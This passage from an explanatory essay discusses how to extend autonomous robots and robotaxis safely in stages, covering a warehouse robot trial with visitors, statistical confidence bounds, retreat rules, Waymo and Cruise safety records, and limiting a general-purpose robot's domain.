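where q_L is the claimed accident rate, p is the confidence in that claim, and q_H is the worst plausible rate if the claim is wrong. Suppose engineers claim one serious injury per 10 million hours around visitors, with 95% confidence, but admit that it could be one per 10,000 hours if they have missed something. The bound is about 51 times the tolerance. Tightening the claim to one per 100 million hours hardly changes it. Raising the confidence to 99% reduces the bound to 11 times the tolerance.

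A backup claim helps even more. Strigini (2025) observes that safety analyses often contain unused facts that would support a weaker claim if the main one failed. In the warehouse, a very low fixed speed near visitors might limit serious injuries to one per million hours even if the robots fail to recognise children. The bound then falls to about 1.5 times the tolerance, which is still too high but close enough for a short trial.

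### Opening the day shift

Before the first tour, the policy should finish its night-time tests, and engineers should work through the list of differences. They also need to measure the guardrail's failure rate again, using staged demands that involve child-sized dummies, wheelchairs and pushchairs. The maker's risk assessment has to cover visitors. Their risk limit should probably be stricter than the staff's, because visitors have no training and may not know they are taking part in a trial.

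The operator could then start with ten robots in one aisle for two hours a day. Small groups of adults would walk through with a guide, and each supervisor would hold a stop button and watch two robots. This gives 20 robot-hours a day, so the first 50 hours take three days and the full 800 take eight weeks of weekday tours. The robots should move at the speed they will use later, because hours at half speed are weak evidence about full speed. If the operator starts slower, the count should restart when the speed goes up.

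Supervision complicates the count because when a supervisor stops a robot and nobody gets hurt, the stop may or may not have prevented an injury. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how engineers can reconstruct from the logs what would have happened without the intervention, though the answer depends on the model they use. It also shows that logs that record errors without their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. For each stop, the warehouse should record whether a visitor was near, who or what stopped the robot, and whether the stop was needed.

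If there are no unsafe demands and near misses stay rare, the operator can follow the steps in the table, which only add more exposure of the same kind. Admitting children or running tours on wet days introduces a new kind of exposure, so each change needs its own staged tests and its own first 50 hours. *CUBICS* (2026) takes a similar approach to automated driving, estimating reliability separately for each situation instead of using one overall average.

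The operator should decide in advance when to retreat:

- If a guide is missing or the floor is wet, the robots in that aisle park until the tour has left.
- If near misses double, exposure goes back to the previous step.
- If a robot makes an unsafe demand near a visitor, daytime work around visitors stops that day.

After an unsafe demand, the simple formula can't be used to justify continued operation. Engineers have to find the cause, and if the fix changes the policy, the count of hours restarts from zero. This will be unpopular if the sales team has booked tours months ahead, so bookings should allow for periods when the robots can't operate.

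A rule of no unsafe demands can't last forever, because a policy exactly at its limit has an 8% chance of making one within 800 hours. After 800 hours, the operator should switch to the ordinary test of 30,000 clean hours, counting only hours with visitors, and add robots gradually. If all 200 robots worked two hours a day, they would take 75 days to reach 30,000 hours.

### What automated taxis have shown

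Automated taxis are the best-documented example of extension in stages. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in 2020, and later added San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In a new city, it usually starts with specialists behind the wheel, then carries employees without a driver, and then opens to the public. Employees also rode on freeways for more than a year before other passengers did in late 2025. To prepare for snow, Waymo sent cars with specialists to places such as Michigan and upstate New York. Its driving grew from about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA, to almost four million a week (about 50 million a quarter) a year later, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

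Waymo's overall crash record is good. In September 2026, the company reported that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to the headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, adds that the gap is wider for pedestrians and cyclists, but cautions that the results depend on the method. The estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed is the weak point of any such comparison.

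An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But the result may not hold everywhere. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

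Deaths are harder to judge. Bishop and colleagues cite a calculation that a car maker would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars kill no more often than the average American driver. Waymo has driven about that far, but those miles span many software versions and several cities.

These averages are also a poor guide to how the cars behave around school buses. When NHTSA's investigators opened their first inquiry after one reported incident, they reasoned that Waymo's cars had driven so many miles that similar incidents had probably happened before. They were right, and the software fix of November 2025 didn't end the problem. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over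 School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026 to find out whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents came after it. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That suggests improvement, but summer holidays took up part of the period, and not every violation leads to a citation.

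Austin's schools had asked Waymo to stop driving around them at pick-up and drop-off times, and said that it refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. Waymo knew where and when the school-bus hazard occurred, so a temporary limit would have removed most of the exposure while engineers worked on the fault, and would have interrupted only a small part of the service. There was some case for refusing, since passengers would have taken other cars and human drivers pass school buses too, but the crash averages were weak evidence about this particular hazard. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be managers continuing school tours because the fleet's average was good, even though a robot had twice moved towards a child.

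School hours are also difficult for other reasons. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off. According to NHTSA, Waymo reported minor injuries. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, so the accident alone doesn't show that the car drove badly. Freeways brought other problems, including the closed lanes and construction zones that led to the recalls of June and November 2026.

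Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into serious trouble soon after expanding its service. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally safe after a crash, but not with a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because the company had not been open about the dragging. Cruise halted driverless service across the country, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

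### Requests that nobody listed

A taxi's task stays much the same from one city to the next, but any user can extend a general-purpose robot's domain by asking in ordinary language for something new. A worker might tell a warehouse robot to mop up a spill, hold a ladder or fetch a bottle of cleaning fluid. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a robot to clean a kitchen and assumes, without saying so, that it won't mix bleach with ammonia. They consider it infeasible to list every such rule, and they expect ordinary users to stumble on unsafe behaviour that designers never anticipated.

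Burton and McDermid would keep the robot's operating domain bounded. They think that systems able to change their own goals should not do safety-related work in open settings, even if that becomes technically feasible. Bounded settings also allow better evidence. Bishop and colleagues expect their method to work over a vehicle's whole life in places such as mines and factories, where safety monitors can be simple, but on public roads only for the early period. Diemert and Weber argue that restricting the domain makes a system less useful, and a lot of uncertainty may remain even inside a restricted domain.

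The opposite view is that broad competence makes a robot safer. A robot that can predict what bleach does needs no separate rule against mixing it with ammonia, and one trained on data from many homes and workplaces should encounter fewer unfamiliar situations. Some evidence supports this view. In the hazard tests by Sosa Guzmán and colleagues, GPT-6 with a plain prompt missed far fewer hazards than the older GPT-4o, and it wrongly rejected no tasks. Waymo's lower crash rates also come from a system that handles highly varied traffic.

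But a robot that recognises a hazard may still fail to avoid it. In HazardArena, robot policies often attempted the hazardous version of a task about as readily as the safe one. Sinha and colleagues note that a robot can produce a sensible plan and then act against it, and that each new skill gives people more ways to misuse the robot. In their survey of long-horizon tasks, Kim and colleagues don't count greater capability or robustness as evidence of safety unless researchers tie it to a reduction in hazards, because a robot can still behave unsafely while completing a task successfully.

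Testing every task separately would show whether each one is safe enough, but it would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that each of 500 tasks causes a hazard less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 attempts without a hazard at each task, or 1.5 million in all. They could instead test 3,000 requests drawn at random from those users make. If none caused a hazard, that would support the same limit for the average request. But, as in the school bus problem, the sample could easily miss a rare danger: a dangerous request that makes up 1 in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in it.

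For now, the evidence favours a bounded domain. Instead of listing permitted tasks, an operator can limit what any task may involve, such as speed, force, heat, blades, chemicals, height and closeness to people, and let users ask for anything within those limits. The warehouse robot could then mop up water but not an unknown liquid, and it would not hold a ladder, because someone would depend on it for support. Within the limits, the robot still needs enough competence to notice that a bottle is leaking or that a worker is joking. Requests outside the limits should go to a person, who can refuse them or propose an extension with its own tests and its own first 50 hours.
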